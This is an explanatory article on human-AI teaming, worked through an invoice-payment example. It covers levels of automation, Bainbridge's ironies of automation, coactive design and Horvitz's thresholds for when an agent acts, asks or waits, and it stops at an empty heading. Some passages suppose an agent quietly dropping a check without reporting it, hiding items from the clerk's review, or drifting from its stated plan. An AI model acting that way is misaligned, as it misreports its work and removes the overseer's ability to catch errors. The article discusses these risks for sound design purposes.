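# Human-AI Teaming: Roles, Initiative and Accountability When AI Agents Work Alongside People

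## What automation, handoff and teaming mean

In human-AI teaming, people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system share a job as members of one team. The idea draws on decades of research into pilots, plant operators and military crews who worked alongside automatic equipment. Interest in it has grown as companies connect language models to email, databases and payment software. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, report that researchers increasingly treat work with such systems as teaming, where they once spoke of automation or handoff. They list role clarity, human oversight and the management of initiative among the central difficulties. These terms all have loose everyday meanings, so it helps to define them using a single example.

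### One invoice desk, three arrangements

A company might receive about 200 supplier invoices a week and have one accounts clerk and one AI agent to process them. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with software tools, rather than only answering questions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it similarly, as software built around one or more AI models that operates in an environment and acts on it. The company's system is an agent because it opens the incoming mail, matches each invoice to a purchase order and schedules the bank transfer. A chatbot that only explains what "payment within 30 days" means is not an agent.

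On Tuesday an invoice for €9,400 arrives from the company's regular packaging supplier. It matches the order, but the bank account number on it is new. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have written the invoice.

Under automation, the machine performs the task without human involvement. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, similarly defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. The company's rule is that the agent pays any invoice under €10,000 that matches a purchase order. The packaging invoice meets the rule, so the agent pays it without human review, as intended. Whether the money reaches the right account depends on whether the person who wrote the rule thought about account numbers.

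Handoff is the transfer of a whole task, or of control over it, from person to machine or back. Here the clerk gives the agent the week's batch on Tuesday morning, turns to other work, and gets back a list of 200 payments in the afternoon. She chose to delegate and can check the result, but she had no part in the work itself. Control can also return to her unexpectedly. Suppose the bank's website rejects the agent's login after 140 payments. The agent stops and returns the other 60 invoices, and the clerk has to work out which suppliers have been paid, which bills fall due today, and what the agent had already found out about them.

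In teaming, people and agents depend on each other's work, can see its state, and can each start or redirect it. The clerk and the agent now work from one list, which shows whether each invoice is matched, in doubt, approved or paid, and why. The agent marks the packaging invoice as doubtful because of the new account and proposes holding it. The clerk calls the supplier on the number in last year's contract. While she waits, she notices that the agent has matched and scheduled a cleaning bill. She remembers that the cleaners did only half the work that month and stops the payment. The agent had compared account numbers, which she probably would not have done, and she knew something about the cleaners that was not in any document. This is called interdependence, meaning that one party's work needs or benefits from the other's.

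In the late 1970s, engineers designing remotely controlled undersea arms distinguished between trading control with a computer and sharing it. A person trades control by giving the computer complete charge of a task, perhaps taking it back later, and shares control when both work on the same task at the same time. Handoff is a form of trading, while teaming is closer to sharing. Theories of joint work add further conditions for teaming, such as each party being able to predict what the other will do.

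### Roles, initiative and accountability

Role clarity is how well everyone knows who holds which tasks, decisions and permissions. It is high if the company has decided that the agent may pay into known accounts, that only the clerk may approve a new one, and that only the finance manager may change either rule. It is low if the clerk assumes that the agent compares account numbers while the person who configured the agent assumes that the clerk does. Both assumptions are reasonable, but nobody compares the numbers, so the company pays the fraudster.

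Initiative means starting an action, question or interruption without being asked. The agent shows initiative when it raises the new account number, and so does the clerk when she stops the cleaning payment. Each question the agent raises takes up the clerk's time, so an agent that queries 150 of the 200 invoices saves her very little work.

In an intervention, a person stops, pauses or redirects an agent. In a correction, a person repairs the agent's plan, action or output. The clerk intervenes when she halts the cleaning payment, and she corrects when she changes the amount from €1,200 to €600. Either can happen alone. She can stop a payment before she knows the right amount, and she can repair a wrong cost code a month later, when there is nothing left to stop. Interventions depend heavily on timing. If the bank executes transfers at four o'clock, she can't stop the payment at five. *When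 Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of how developers document the controls around their agents, points out that a human "in the loop" has no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change.

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organization to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. If the €9,400 goes to a fraudster, the agent's log may help to explain what happened, but the agent cannot repay the money or be disciplined. The company still owes the packaging supplier, and somebody there will have to answer to management. *When Agents Act Unwatched* distinguishes oversight, which concerns when an agent may proceed, pause, ask, stop or hand off, from governance, which concerns who authorized an act, what record makes it open to review, who may question it and what repair remains possible. A company can do well on one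 and badly on the other. For example, the clerk may have a working stop button even though nobody has written down who allowed the agent to pay into new accounts.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long used finer divisions than these three arrangements. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The scale runs from the person making every decision to the computer deciding, acting, and choosing whether to tell the person. At some levels in between, the computer acts only if the person approves, or acts unless the person stops it in time. Sheridan explained in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was a response to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance,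 but the 1978 report had not set out to provide any.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function can be automated to a different level. For example, the invoice agent might read and match every invoice by itself, recommend a payment date, and transfer money only after the clerk agrees. They also stressed that automation changes people's work rather than merely reducing it.

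*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces a line from these two works through the levels of driving automation to the scales now used for AI agents. One of these scales is by Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple calculating program that runs all day in the background has high autonomy. To show this, they describe how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and request, would behave with its user in each of five roles. At the invoice desk, the roles look roughly like this.

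| User's role | On the invoice desk | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk processes the invoices; the agent looks up orders and suggests cost codes | The clerk's own work, with a tool |
| Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the invoices between them, and the clerk can take over any of the agent's | Teaming |
| Consultant | The agent plans and runs the batch and asks the clerk for advice; she can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over | Between teaming and handoff |
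| Approver | The agent turns to the clerk only when it is stuck or a risky payment needs a green light | Handoff, with control returning at set points |
| Observer | The agent pays; the clerk can only monitor | Automation |

The same label can describe the AI's role in one such scale and the human's in another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reproduces the scale by Feng and colleagues and an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, both of which use the label "consultant". In the earlier scale, the AI is the consultant and takes a substantive part only when a human invokes it, whereas in the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work.

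A level of automation also doesn't specify what information the person sees, which matters for teaming. Two companies may both require the clerk's approval for every payment, but one shows her the old and new account numbers side by side, while the other shows her only a name and an amount. The level is the same at both companies, but only the first company's clerk could catch the fraud.

### Bainbridge's argument about people who only watch

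Having a clerk monitor an AI agent may not give a company both the speed of automation and the safety of human judgement. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument against relying on this arrangement. It examined process plants and flight decks where a computer ran the process and a human operator had to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, often with little thought about how to support that person.

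Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, because physical skills deteriorate without use and people retrieve knowledge well only if they retrieve it often. Yet operators usually have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than average. She added that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

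Awareness of the current situation is a separate problem, because even a skilled person needs time to build it. Operators of manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who receives control without warning has to make decisions with minimal information.

Bainbridge concluded from studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that operators must judge whether the computer is deciding well, even though the company installed it because it decides better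 or faster than they do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also suggested that the most reliable systems, which seldom need an operator, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

This applies less to the clerk than to a reactor operator, because her work requires no manual dexterity and most bills can wait until tomorrow. But after a year of handing over whole batches, she no longer remembers which suppliers bill twice or what a normal packaging order costs. When 60 invoices come back to her on a Tuesday afternoon, she is slower than she used to be and more likely to approve one she shouldn't.

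Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to present-day agents. The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while supervising software that produces plans, tool calls and text faster than she can review them. Repeated requests for permission lead to what they call approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They are then likely to over-rely on the agent, accepting its work when it is wrong. This is a position paper based on other people's studies, and they describe some of that evidence as early. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the classic theory of supervision dealt with physical systems where it was clear what counted as correct. With agents that is often unclear, which probably makes the supervisor's job harder.

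The arrangement is also hard on the person who watches. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially where society still holds them responsible for the result. Accountability-authority asymmetry means having to answer for a decision without any real power to make or change it, as when a clerk signs off on 200 payments she had no time to read.

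All this is a reason to keep people involved in the work itself, and Bainbridge ended by calling for better methods of human-computer collaboration. But she also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. A shared list of invoices can fail in the same way, or it can become a column of "approve" buttons that returns the clerk to monitoring.

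### Teaming and the word "teammate"

Teaming, as used here, describes how people and agents arrange their work. The teammate label means describing an agent as a colleague, teammate or employee, whatever the arrangement. If the company named its agent Nora, gave it a photograph and a line on the organization chart, and let it pay by rule with nobody looking, it would be using the label without teaming. If it ran the shared list with an agent called "payments module", it would still be teaming.

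*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on AI in military operations by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, defines a team by its common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. A soldier's helmet and map are tools, not team members, however heavily the soldier relies on them. People who separately report to an officer and receive orders are not a team either. The committee also rejected the assumption that team members must have equal authority or responsibility, so a clerk and an AI agent can be a team even if the clerk can overrule the agent on every invoice.

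Other research, cited by the National Academies committee, measures "teammate-likeness", the extent to which an operator perceives an agent as a benevolent, communicative and interdependent partner and not simply as a tool. The clerk might rate Nora highly on such a scale and still be unable to stop a payment. Researchers disagree over the teammate metaphor. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects it because it may mislead users about what they are getting. The committee kept it as a goal for designers but conceded that the systems of 2022 fell well short.

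### Mixed arrangements

Few real systems use one arrangement throughout. Bainbridge described plants in which normal running and shut-down might be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions remained manual. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) allows an actor's level of autonomy to vary with the task, the context and the rules of the collaboration. The invoice company would probably also mix arrangements, for example by automating bills under €500 from known suppliers, handing over the routine monthly batch, and keeping new accounts and disputed amounts for joint work. A single invoice can also move between arrangements, as when the agent begins to pay by rule, finds a discrepancy and brings in the clerk.

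It therefore makes more sense to classify each task as automated, handed over or shared than to classify a whole system. Mixing the arrangements also makes role clarity more important, because the clerk has to know which one applies to the invoice in front of her. If she believes the agent will consult her about every new bank account, but the rule for matched invoices under €10,000 still applies, she will wait for a question about the packaging supplier that the agent never asks.

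## Theories of joint work between people and machines

A shared list lets the clerk and the agent work together but does not ensure that they will. Researchers have used studies of human teams to work out what else joint work requires, and designers have tried to turn their findings into specifications. Most of this work concerned aircraft, robots and military command, and much of it predates language models.

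### Four requirements for joint activity

Herbert Clark, who studied how people use language, described joint activities, in which what one person does depends on what another does over a sustained sequence of actions. A pianist may play the same notes in a duet as in a solo, but in the duet she also has to follow her partner. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) asked what such activity would demand of software and robots. They argue that people in a joint activity have to agree to work together, predict each other's actions, direct each other and maintain common ground.

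They call the agreement a Basic Compact. It is often unspoken, and people have to keep renewing it. Drivers on a highway have one, since each gives up some short-term advantage so that all can travel safely. Anyone who leaves the compact has to warn the others, as a driver rushing a passenger to hospital might do by switching on the hazard lights. Joint work breaks down when someone leaves without warning. At the invoice desk, the supplier records might go offline, and the agent could no longer compare account numbers. If it keeps matching invoices without reporting the problem, the clerk will rely on a check that the agent is no longer doing.

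Predictability matters because people can plan their own work only if they know roughly what their partners will do. Skilled teams learn this from long experience, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead. Making an agent more adaptable can also make it less predictable. For example, an agent might learn that a clerk always approves small courier bills and stop showing them to her. She may then search the payment log for whatever else has disappeared from her list, which takes longer than approving the courier bills did.

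Directability is the capacity to redirect another party's work as conditions and priorities change. Klein, Woods and colleagues favour doing this through policies, which are limits on an agent's behaviour that people can alter while it runs, without rewriting its code. Without directability, a clerk can see an agent making a mistake but can do little about it. For example, if her only control is a switch for the whole agent, she has to halt 200 payments to stop one.

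Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. During an Army exercise that the researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The display gave everyone the same information but did not show who had taken it in, so the brigade commander telephoned one of his staff to make sure he had noticed the event. A more dangerous case occurs when ice on an aircraft's wing makes the lift uneven. The automation compensates without any visible sign until it nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew may then take over too late or unprepared.

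Fixed alarms are the usual remedy, but they tend to go off too early and too often, or too late. Every signal and check needed for coordination also takes time, so Klein, Woods and colleagues want agents to fit in with the operator's needs to keep that time short. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had earlier given designers a shorter list of two basic characteristics, observability and directability. Users need to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a need.

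The four requirements come from studies of human coordination and from experience with automated equipment. Nobody had tested whether human-agent teams that meet all four do better than teams that meet only two. Klein, Woods and colleagues also doubted that any machine foreseeable at the time could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They imagined future agents as team members like young children or novices, who take language literally and have little sense of what others need to know. Language models have since become far better at conversation, but an agent that describes its plan fluently may still depart from it.

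### Coactive design

A programmer can build very little from a principle like "be predictable". In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) devised a method for turning such principles into specific system features. They object to the common practice of dividing a job into tasks and assigning each to a person or a machine, because it leaves out how the two affect each other's work.

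Johnson and colleagues' method depends on a distinction between hard and soft interdependence. Interdependence is hard when one party cannot do the job without the other, as when a load weighs more than the 50 pounds a robot can lift. It is soft when a party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a progress report. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft interdependence. They also point out that help creates new needs. A guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person now has to be able to tell the dog where to go.

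A designer using the method works through these steps:

1. Divide the job into subtasks and list the knowledge, skills and resources that each requires.
2. List the possible arrangements for each subtask, naming one party as performer and the others as supporters.
3. Rate the performer: can do it alone, can do it but not with full reliability, can do part of it, or cannot do it.
4. Rate each supporter: cannot help, must help, can make the work more reliable, or can make it more efficient.
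5. Choose which of these relationships the system will support, and derive from each what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Build the features, then check whether each one has disturbed any of the other relationships.

Applied to the invoice agent, the first five steps might give the following table.

| Subtask | Performer | Supporter | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
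|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoice to order | Agent; not fully reliable, as the documents may not show whether the supplier did the work | Clerk; makes it more reliable | Clerk sees each match and the documents behind it | Agent compares documents only | Clerk can reject a match |
| Spot a changed bank account | Agent; can do it alone | Clerk; adds little | Clerk sees the old and new numbers | Agent holds every changed account, whatever the amount | Clerk can add a hold of her own |
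| Confirm the new account | Clerk; can do it alone | Agent; saves time by finding the telephone number in last year's contract | The list shows the result of the call | Payment waits until the clerk records a result | Her entry releases or cancels the payment |
| Send the payment | Agent; not fully reliable, as the bank may reject its login | Clerk; can pay by hand | Clerk sees which payments have gone | Transfers run at four o'clock | Clerk can stop any single payment before four |

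The entries on the right follow from those on the left. In the third row, the clerk makes the call because the agent has no telephone. She must see that the account has changed before she can make it, and the call protects the company only if its result can stop the payment. The payment must also wait until she finishes the call, or the money may leave first.

The fraud described earlier got through because nobody had settled who compared account numbers. The method produces role clarity by naming one performer in the second row, so anyone who disagrees can say so before the first invoice arrives. That row also conflicts with the company's €10,000 rule, so somebody has to choose between them.

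The table, however, rates only what each party is able to do, and a clerk who is able to approve a €50,000 payment may not be permitted to. Johnson and colleagues count permissions and authority among the relationships that bind a team, but their ratings do not record them. A company would need to add a column for who may decide and another for who is accountable for the result.

The main evidence for coactive design comes from a robotics competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2013. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a spigot. Twenty-six teams qualified, and the team using coactive design won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up.

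The method changed how the team automated the grasping and lifting of the hose. They first replayed a recorded sequence of movements, which failed repeatedly because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip during the replay. The engineers then let the operator step through the sequence and preview each action, but this was not enough, because any failure meant starting again with a new recording. The arrangement worked reliably only when the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. In the five hose runs, the operator paused the sequences about nine times per run and made about seven corrections. Eight of the 50 sequences still failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

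A single win by the method's inventors is not enough to separate the effect of the method from that of their skill, and Johnson and colleagues admit that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it. Each team in the competition also had a person to attend to one robot for up to half an hour at a time. A clerk who paused and checked that often could not process 200 invoices a week, so a business has to be more selective about which relationships to support.

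### Shared awareness and why it may not last

Even when a system makes everything observable, a person may misread what she sees. Mica Endsley's 1995 model divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving relevant cues, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The clerk perceives that the packaging supplier's account number is new, comprehends that this could be fraud, and projects that the money will leave at four o'clock unless someone stops it.

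Team situation awareness extends situation awareness to people who depend on each other. Their perceptions, interpretations and expectations must fit together well enough for them to coordinate, though they need not all know the same things. They coordinate through shared mental models, which are similar understandings of the task and each member's role. They build these models through training and joint experience. When a colleague does something unexpected, the others find out why and adjust, so a team's understanding should improve as its members work together.

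Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, question whether this process still works when one member is an agent. An agent may change its plan during a task, and its explanations may read well but have little basis. Its priorities, tools and limits may also change between sessions because a vendor has updated the model or the agent has stored new information about its user. The team's awareness of the agent may therefore be out of date within days.

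Suppose the clerk and the agent have long paid bills on their due dates. After an update, the agent gives more weight to discounts for early payment and schedules 60 bills for payment today. The clerk sees on the list that every invoice is correctly matched and every account is familiar. She and the agent agree about the state of the work, but she expects the payments to go out over the next three weeks. Lou and colleagues would describe this as a failure of projection congruence, the degree to which people and AI anticipate similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. They call the wider problem "oversight decoupling", in which a person follows the state of a task but not the changing policy behind the agent's choices.

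More interaction might not correct the error. An agent can revise its plan faster than a person can follow, and its early steps can limit later options. A plausible intermediate result can also anchor the person's thinking, so that she checks the details but never questions the approach. If the agent then adapts to her approval, it adapts to a judgement its own earlier output helped form. A correction can also go out of date. If the clerk taught the agent how to order payments under the old priorities, that lesson helps little once the priorities change.

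For this reason Lou and colleagues want organizations to require agents to get fresh authorization at certain points, for example before going beyond the original task, committing money irreversibly or passing work to another system. They also want agents to record which inputs they used, what they inferred about the user's intentions and which next steps they considered, so that researchers can compare these with the user's expectations.

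Lou and colleagues' article is a commentary with a research agenda, and it reports no experiment showing that shared awareness decays in this way. The problem is also not wholly new to the theory, since Klein, Woods and colleagues had already insisted that people must keep renewing their compact and repairing false assumptions. Lou and colleagues add a reason to think that the repairs themselves may make matters worse. How much this matters depends on how freely the agent can change. A company can remove much of the uncertainty between sessions by holding the model version, the payment rules and the agent's permissions fixed, and by telling the clerk whenever it changes one of them, but it cannot do the same for an agent whose job is to devise its own plan.

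### From supervision to teaming

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that teaming could be a better way to control AI as well as to get work done. They contrast it with supervisory control, in which a person gives a machine intermittent instructions, monitors it and intervenes if something goes wrong. Supervisory control provides only what they call negative control, the correction of errors. In positive control, people contribute to the system's behaviour throughout the work, so they can use its abilities as well as limit its mistakes.

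Tsamados and colleagues begin their case with the failures of supervision. The US Army's Patriot missile system has a history of firing on friendly forces and detecting targets that did not exist. After an investigation, the Army acknowledged that training standards were missing, that procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and that operators commonly lost awareness of what was in the air. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice explains part of this, and Tsamados and colleagues add that organizations can make the problem worse. When operators intervene badly, managers may conclude that the system needs more automation, which gives the operators even less practice.

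Tsamados and colleagues expect large general-purpose models to make supervision even harder. Such a model works faster than its supervisor, and its answers vary, so she has trouble defining abnormal behaviour. It also cannot reliably indicate which tasks it is unable to do. People still have to write its prompts and verify its results, so they do more than monitor it. People who lose their sense of control may also feel less responsible for what happens. Tsamados and colleagues conclude that an operator's responsibility should shrink along with her real authority, which is an argument against accountability-authority asymmetry.

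Some theories of joint work call for shared representations of the task, two-way communication, commitment, and conventions built up over repeated work, instead of supervision. Commitment here means that an agent fixes its course of action when others need to rely on it, so that they can recognize any departure as a possible malfunction or attack. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise argues that a system designed as a teammate can adapt how it works with people. For some settings, it also proposes the simpler safeguard of restricting what the technology may do, for instance by banning weaponized land robots from cities.

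These models are hard to work with for the same reasons they are hard to supervise, and the failures of supervision do not show that teaming works. Tsamados and colleagues say that shared representation is arguably the hardest of their requirements to meet with such models, whose internal workings people cannot easily interpret. They acknowledge that most studies of human-machine teams use short simulated tasks, and that teaming researchers have paid more attention to performance than to control. They allow that supervision could become the main approach again if developers turned to more predictable kinds of AI. They add that some uses may be too risky for AI even with a person in control.

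Their version of teaming is also hard to reconcile with clear roles. They reserve the term for arrangements in which tasks and roles change during the work, but a clerk needs to know who is checking account numbers today. Coactive design partly solves this, because its table can list several arrangements for the same subtask in advance. For example, the company could decide that the agent normally sends payments and that the clerk takes over if the bank rejects the agent's login. Roles can then change without surprising anyone, at least in situations that somebody foresaw.

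### Objections to machine teammates

Some critics doubt that a machine can be a teammate. In 2007, researchers who had examined what human teams need to succeed argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. They expected that robots might therefore be untrustworthy and that people would reject them from their teams. They recommended looking for other ways to organize groups of people and robots.

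Teaming theorists can reply that the parties to joint work need to complement each other but need not be alike. A guide dog does not share its owner's understanding of a trip to the bank, yet the two travel safely because each can respond to the other. Klein, Woods and colleagues had already accepted that machines might be capable of only a restricted compact. Tsamados and colleagues define commitment in a way that requires stable behaviour but no sense of self.

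The reply works for coordination but is weaker on trust. Colleagues believe a new clerk who promises to check account numbers partly because she has a job and a reputation to lose. The agent has neither, so the company has to rely on things it can verify, such as test results, payment limits and logs, and on a named person who is accountable for them.

Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates because he thinks it distracts designers from giving users good controls and may obscure the fact that people remain responsible. He argues that engineers should build powerful tools that leave people in control, and that they can increase automation and human control together. For example, a camera can set the focus and exposure by itself while the photographer chooses the picture and the moment.

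Much of this is compatible with coactive design. The winning robotics team built previews, adjustable virtual arms and a way to correct each step, all of which would also suit a machine designed as a tool. But Klein, Woods and colleagues reject the advice, sometimes given to developers, that automation should be barely noticeable. They think people need to see a complex machine as a participant with its own current goals and next steps, because otherwise its actions will surprise them.

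Teaming theorists also want agents to help negotiate goals when circumstances change, whereas the user of a tool sets the goals herself. Shneiderman's position is more convincing at an invoice desk, where the finance manager can decide what to pay and when, and the company gains little from an agent that bargains over it. The teaming theorists' case is stronger when nobody can specify the job in advance, as when a robot in a collapsed building finds its planned route blocked and its operator cannot see what lies behind the rubble.

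## When an agent should act, ask or wait

Designers have to decide what a machine may do on its own initiative, whether they regard it as a tool or a teammate. An invoice agent that pays a doubtful bill may lose the company money. If it asks about every bill, it takes up the clerk's day, and if it always waits, suppliers go unpaid. An interface researcher worked out a rule for this choice in the 1990s, and others have recently begun to test whether agents built on language models choose well.

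### Acting or waiting

In the late 1990s, some interface researchers wanted to build agents that guess what a user needs, while others wanted to improve the controls that users operate themselves. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz argued for combining the two. Under mixed initiative, either the person or the software may take the next step, and the person can easily start, stop or refine what the software does. His test system, LookOut, worked alongside Microsoft's email program. It estimated from the text of each message how likely the reader was to want her calendar, and could then open it at the right day or draft an appointment.

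Such software never knows for certain what the user wants, so Horvitz treats each action as a bet. It has four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or does not, and the software either takes it or does not. Let *p* be the probability that she wants it. Let *B* be the gain from acting, compared with waiting, when she wants the action, and *L* the loss from acting when she does not. On average, acting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*L*, so it beats waiting when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*. This rearranges to

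*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, the agent should act when it is more than 50% sure it is right. If a mistake would do three times as much harm, the agent should be more than 75% sure. A more capable agent may estimate its chance of being right more accurately, but the threshold depends only on the stakes.

The threshold for acting can change during the day. Horvitz points out that it rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when she is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. An invoice agent that is 80% sure might therefore be right to hold a payment at noon but send it at 3:50 p.m., if missing the bank's deadline would mean a late fee.

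LookOut was uncertain only about what the user wanted. The invoice agent is also uncertain about a fact, namely who owns the account. The clerk wants to pay the packaging supplier but not a fraudster imitating it, so "wanted" here has to mean what she would want if she knew whose account it was.

### Asking as a third option

Horvitz then adds the option of asking the user. If she wants the action, asking is slightly worse than acting because the question takes up her time, but if she doesn't want it, asking is usually much better. The software therefore needs two thresholds, so that it waits when *p* is below the lower one, acts when *p* is above the higher one, and asks in between.

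The packaging invoice can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that a wanted payment is worth 10 points to the company, an unwanted one costs 30, waiting is worth 0 and a question costs 2. Suppose also that the clerk always answers correctly. The average results are then:

- waiting: 0
- asking: 10*p* − 2
- acting: 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*)

The agent should wait if *p* is at most 0.20, act if *p* is above 0.93, and ask if *p* is in between. If it could not ask, it would act when *p* was 0.75 or above. For example, if the agent is 85% sure that the new account is genuine, paying at once earns 4 points on average, but asking first earns 6.5.

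If an unwanted payment loses 300 points, the agent should still start asking when it is 20% sure, but it should not act alone until it is 99.3% sure. Few agents can estimate their own reliability that precisely. An agent that reports 99.5% confidence but is right only 98% of the time would act and earn 3.8 points per invoice, when asking would have earned 7.8. For serious mistakes, the company may do better to set the threshold itself, for instance by requiring the agent to ask about every changed account. LookOut similarly let its users set both thresholds directly.

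So far the clerk has answered every question correctly. Suppose instead that she is tired and approves all the wanted payments the agent asks her about, but also half the unwanted ones. Asking is now worth 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) − 2, and it is the best choice only when *p* is between 0.68 and 0.87.

| Illustrative case | Wait below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk catches every unwanted payment; mistake costs 30 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.93 | 0.93 |
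| Clerk catches every unwanted payment; mistake costs 300 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Clerk approves half of unwanted payments; mistake costs 30 | 0.68 | 0.68 and 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Clerk approves three quarters of unwanted payments; mistake costs 30 | 0.75 | Never | 0.75 |

The value of asking for approval depends on how carefully the person reviews the request. An agent that is 50% sure about the invoice should ask an attentive clerk but hold the invoice if the clerk is distracted, because a careless "yes" would send the money. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers miss errors, but the calculation already gives a reason not to add approval prompts without giving reviewers time to read them.

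In the table, the agent's threshold for acting alone falls from 0.93 to 0.87 when the clerk pays less attention. This is uncomfortable because it makes poor oversight a reason for less oversight. A company can avoid this by improving the clerk's answers, for example by showing her the old and new account numbers together. It can also have the agent ask fewer questions to limit approval fatigue, which the calculation leaves out because it treats each question separately.

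### Choosing the moment

An agent can also wait for a better moment. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on an email before opening the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before offering help. If a user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a delay that depended on how likely she was to want the service. When it could not work out the exact day of a meeting, it showed her the relevant week and let her finish the scheduling.

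An invoice agent could follow the same approach by saving its questions until the clerk finishes a batch, or by preparing a payment without sending it. It would have to treat her silence as a refusal, because she may be at lunch. Horvitz's timing data come from a few users of one program, and he reports no trial in which people with LookOut did better than people without it. His rule follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't give a company the values of *p*, *B* and *L*.

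### Deciding which tasks to hand over

In a handoff, the person has to decide whether to delegate before the agent starts. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who either makes a decision herself or passes it to a machine that acts without her review. She and the machine each see some features of a case, possibly different ones. Cases that look the same to her form a category, and she has to treat them all alike. She hands over a category if the machine does better in it on average than she does.

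Greenwood and colleagues' main example has 16 equally likely cases, in a grid of four rows and four columns. The person sees only a case's row, and the machine receives only its column. The right answer to each case is a number, and the penalty is the square of the error. In three rows, the right answer is 40 in one column and between 0 and 8 in the others. In the remaining row, it is always 40.

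The person answers the constant row of 40s perfectly but does badly in the mixed rows, where she can only give the average. The most accurate machine gives the average of each column. She keeps the constant row and hands the machine the three mixed ones, but its answers are still too high because its averages include the row she kept. If its designer leaves that row out, the machine does worse alone but far better with her. These are the average penalties, calculated from the grid:

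| Who decides | Machine alone | Person and machine together |
|---|---|---|
| Machine designed for all four rows | 202 | 54.5 |
| Machine designed for the three rows she hands over | 268 | 5.3 |

The person alone would incur 204. Greenwood and colleagues prove that in other cases the gap between the two joint results can be arbitrarily large, so the most accurate machine may not be the best delegate. The clerk might keep all the cleaning bills because she can see whether the cleaners came. An agent trained on every invoice, including the disputed cleaning bills, might learn to doubt ordinary bills that resemble them. It would probably serve her better if its developers trained it only on invoices from the suppliers she leaves to it.

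To design the best delegate, the designer has to choose which categories to leave to the person. Greenwood and colleagues prove that no efficient method can solve this problem in general, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, though efficient methods exist for some simpler cases. A company can also release a general agent, see where people use it, retrain it for those uses and repeat. This process eventually settles, though not always on the best design. In simulations with simple tasks, its results came close to the best design as the number of features grew. A vendor that wants people to use its agent as widely as possible may have reason to choose a different design, which in the model can be much worse for the team.

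These results come from calculation and simulation, with no human participants. They assume that the person knows who does better in each category and has no preference for keeping control, although Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that real people often have one. A specialized delegate also depends on the person knowing how the work is divided. If a temporary clerk does not know this and hands over everything, the average penalty is 268, worse than if she had used no machine.

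Categories can also cause over-reliance. To the clerk, the fraudster's invoice looks like any other packaging invoice, so she hands it over with the rest. The agent can see the new account number, but in this model a delegate cannot ask her about it. An agent that can ask would protect her when items in the same category differ in ways she cannot see.

### Initiative and autonomy

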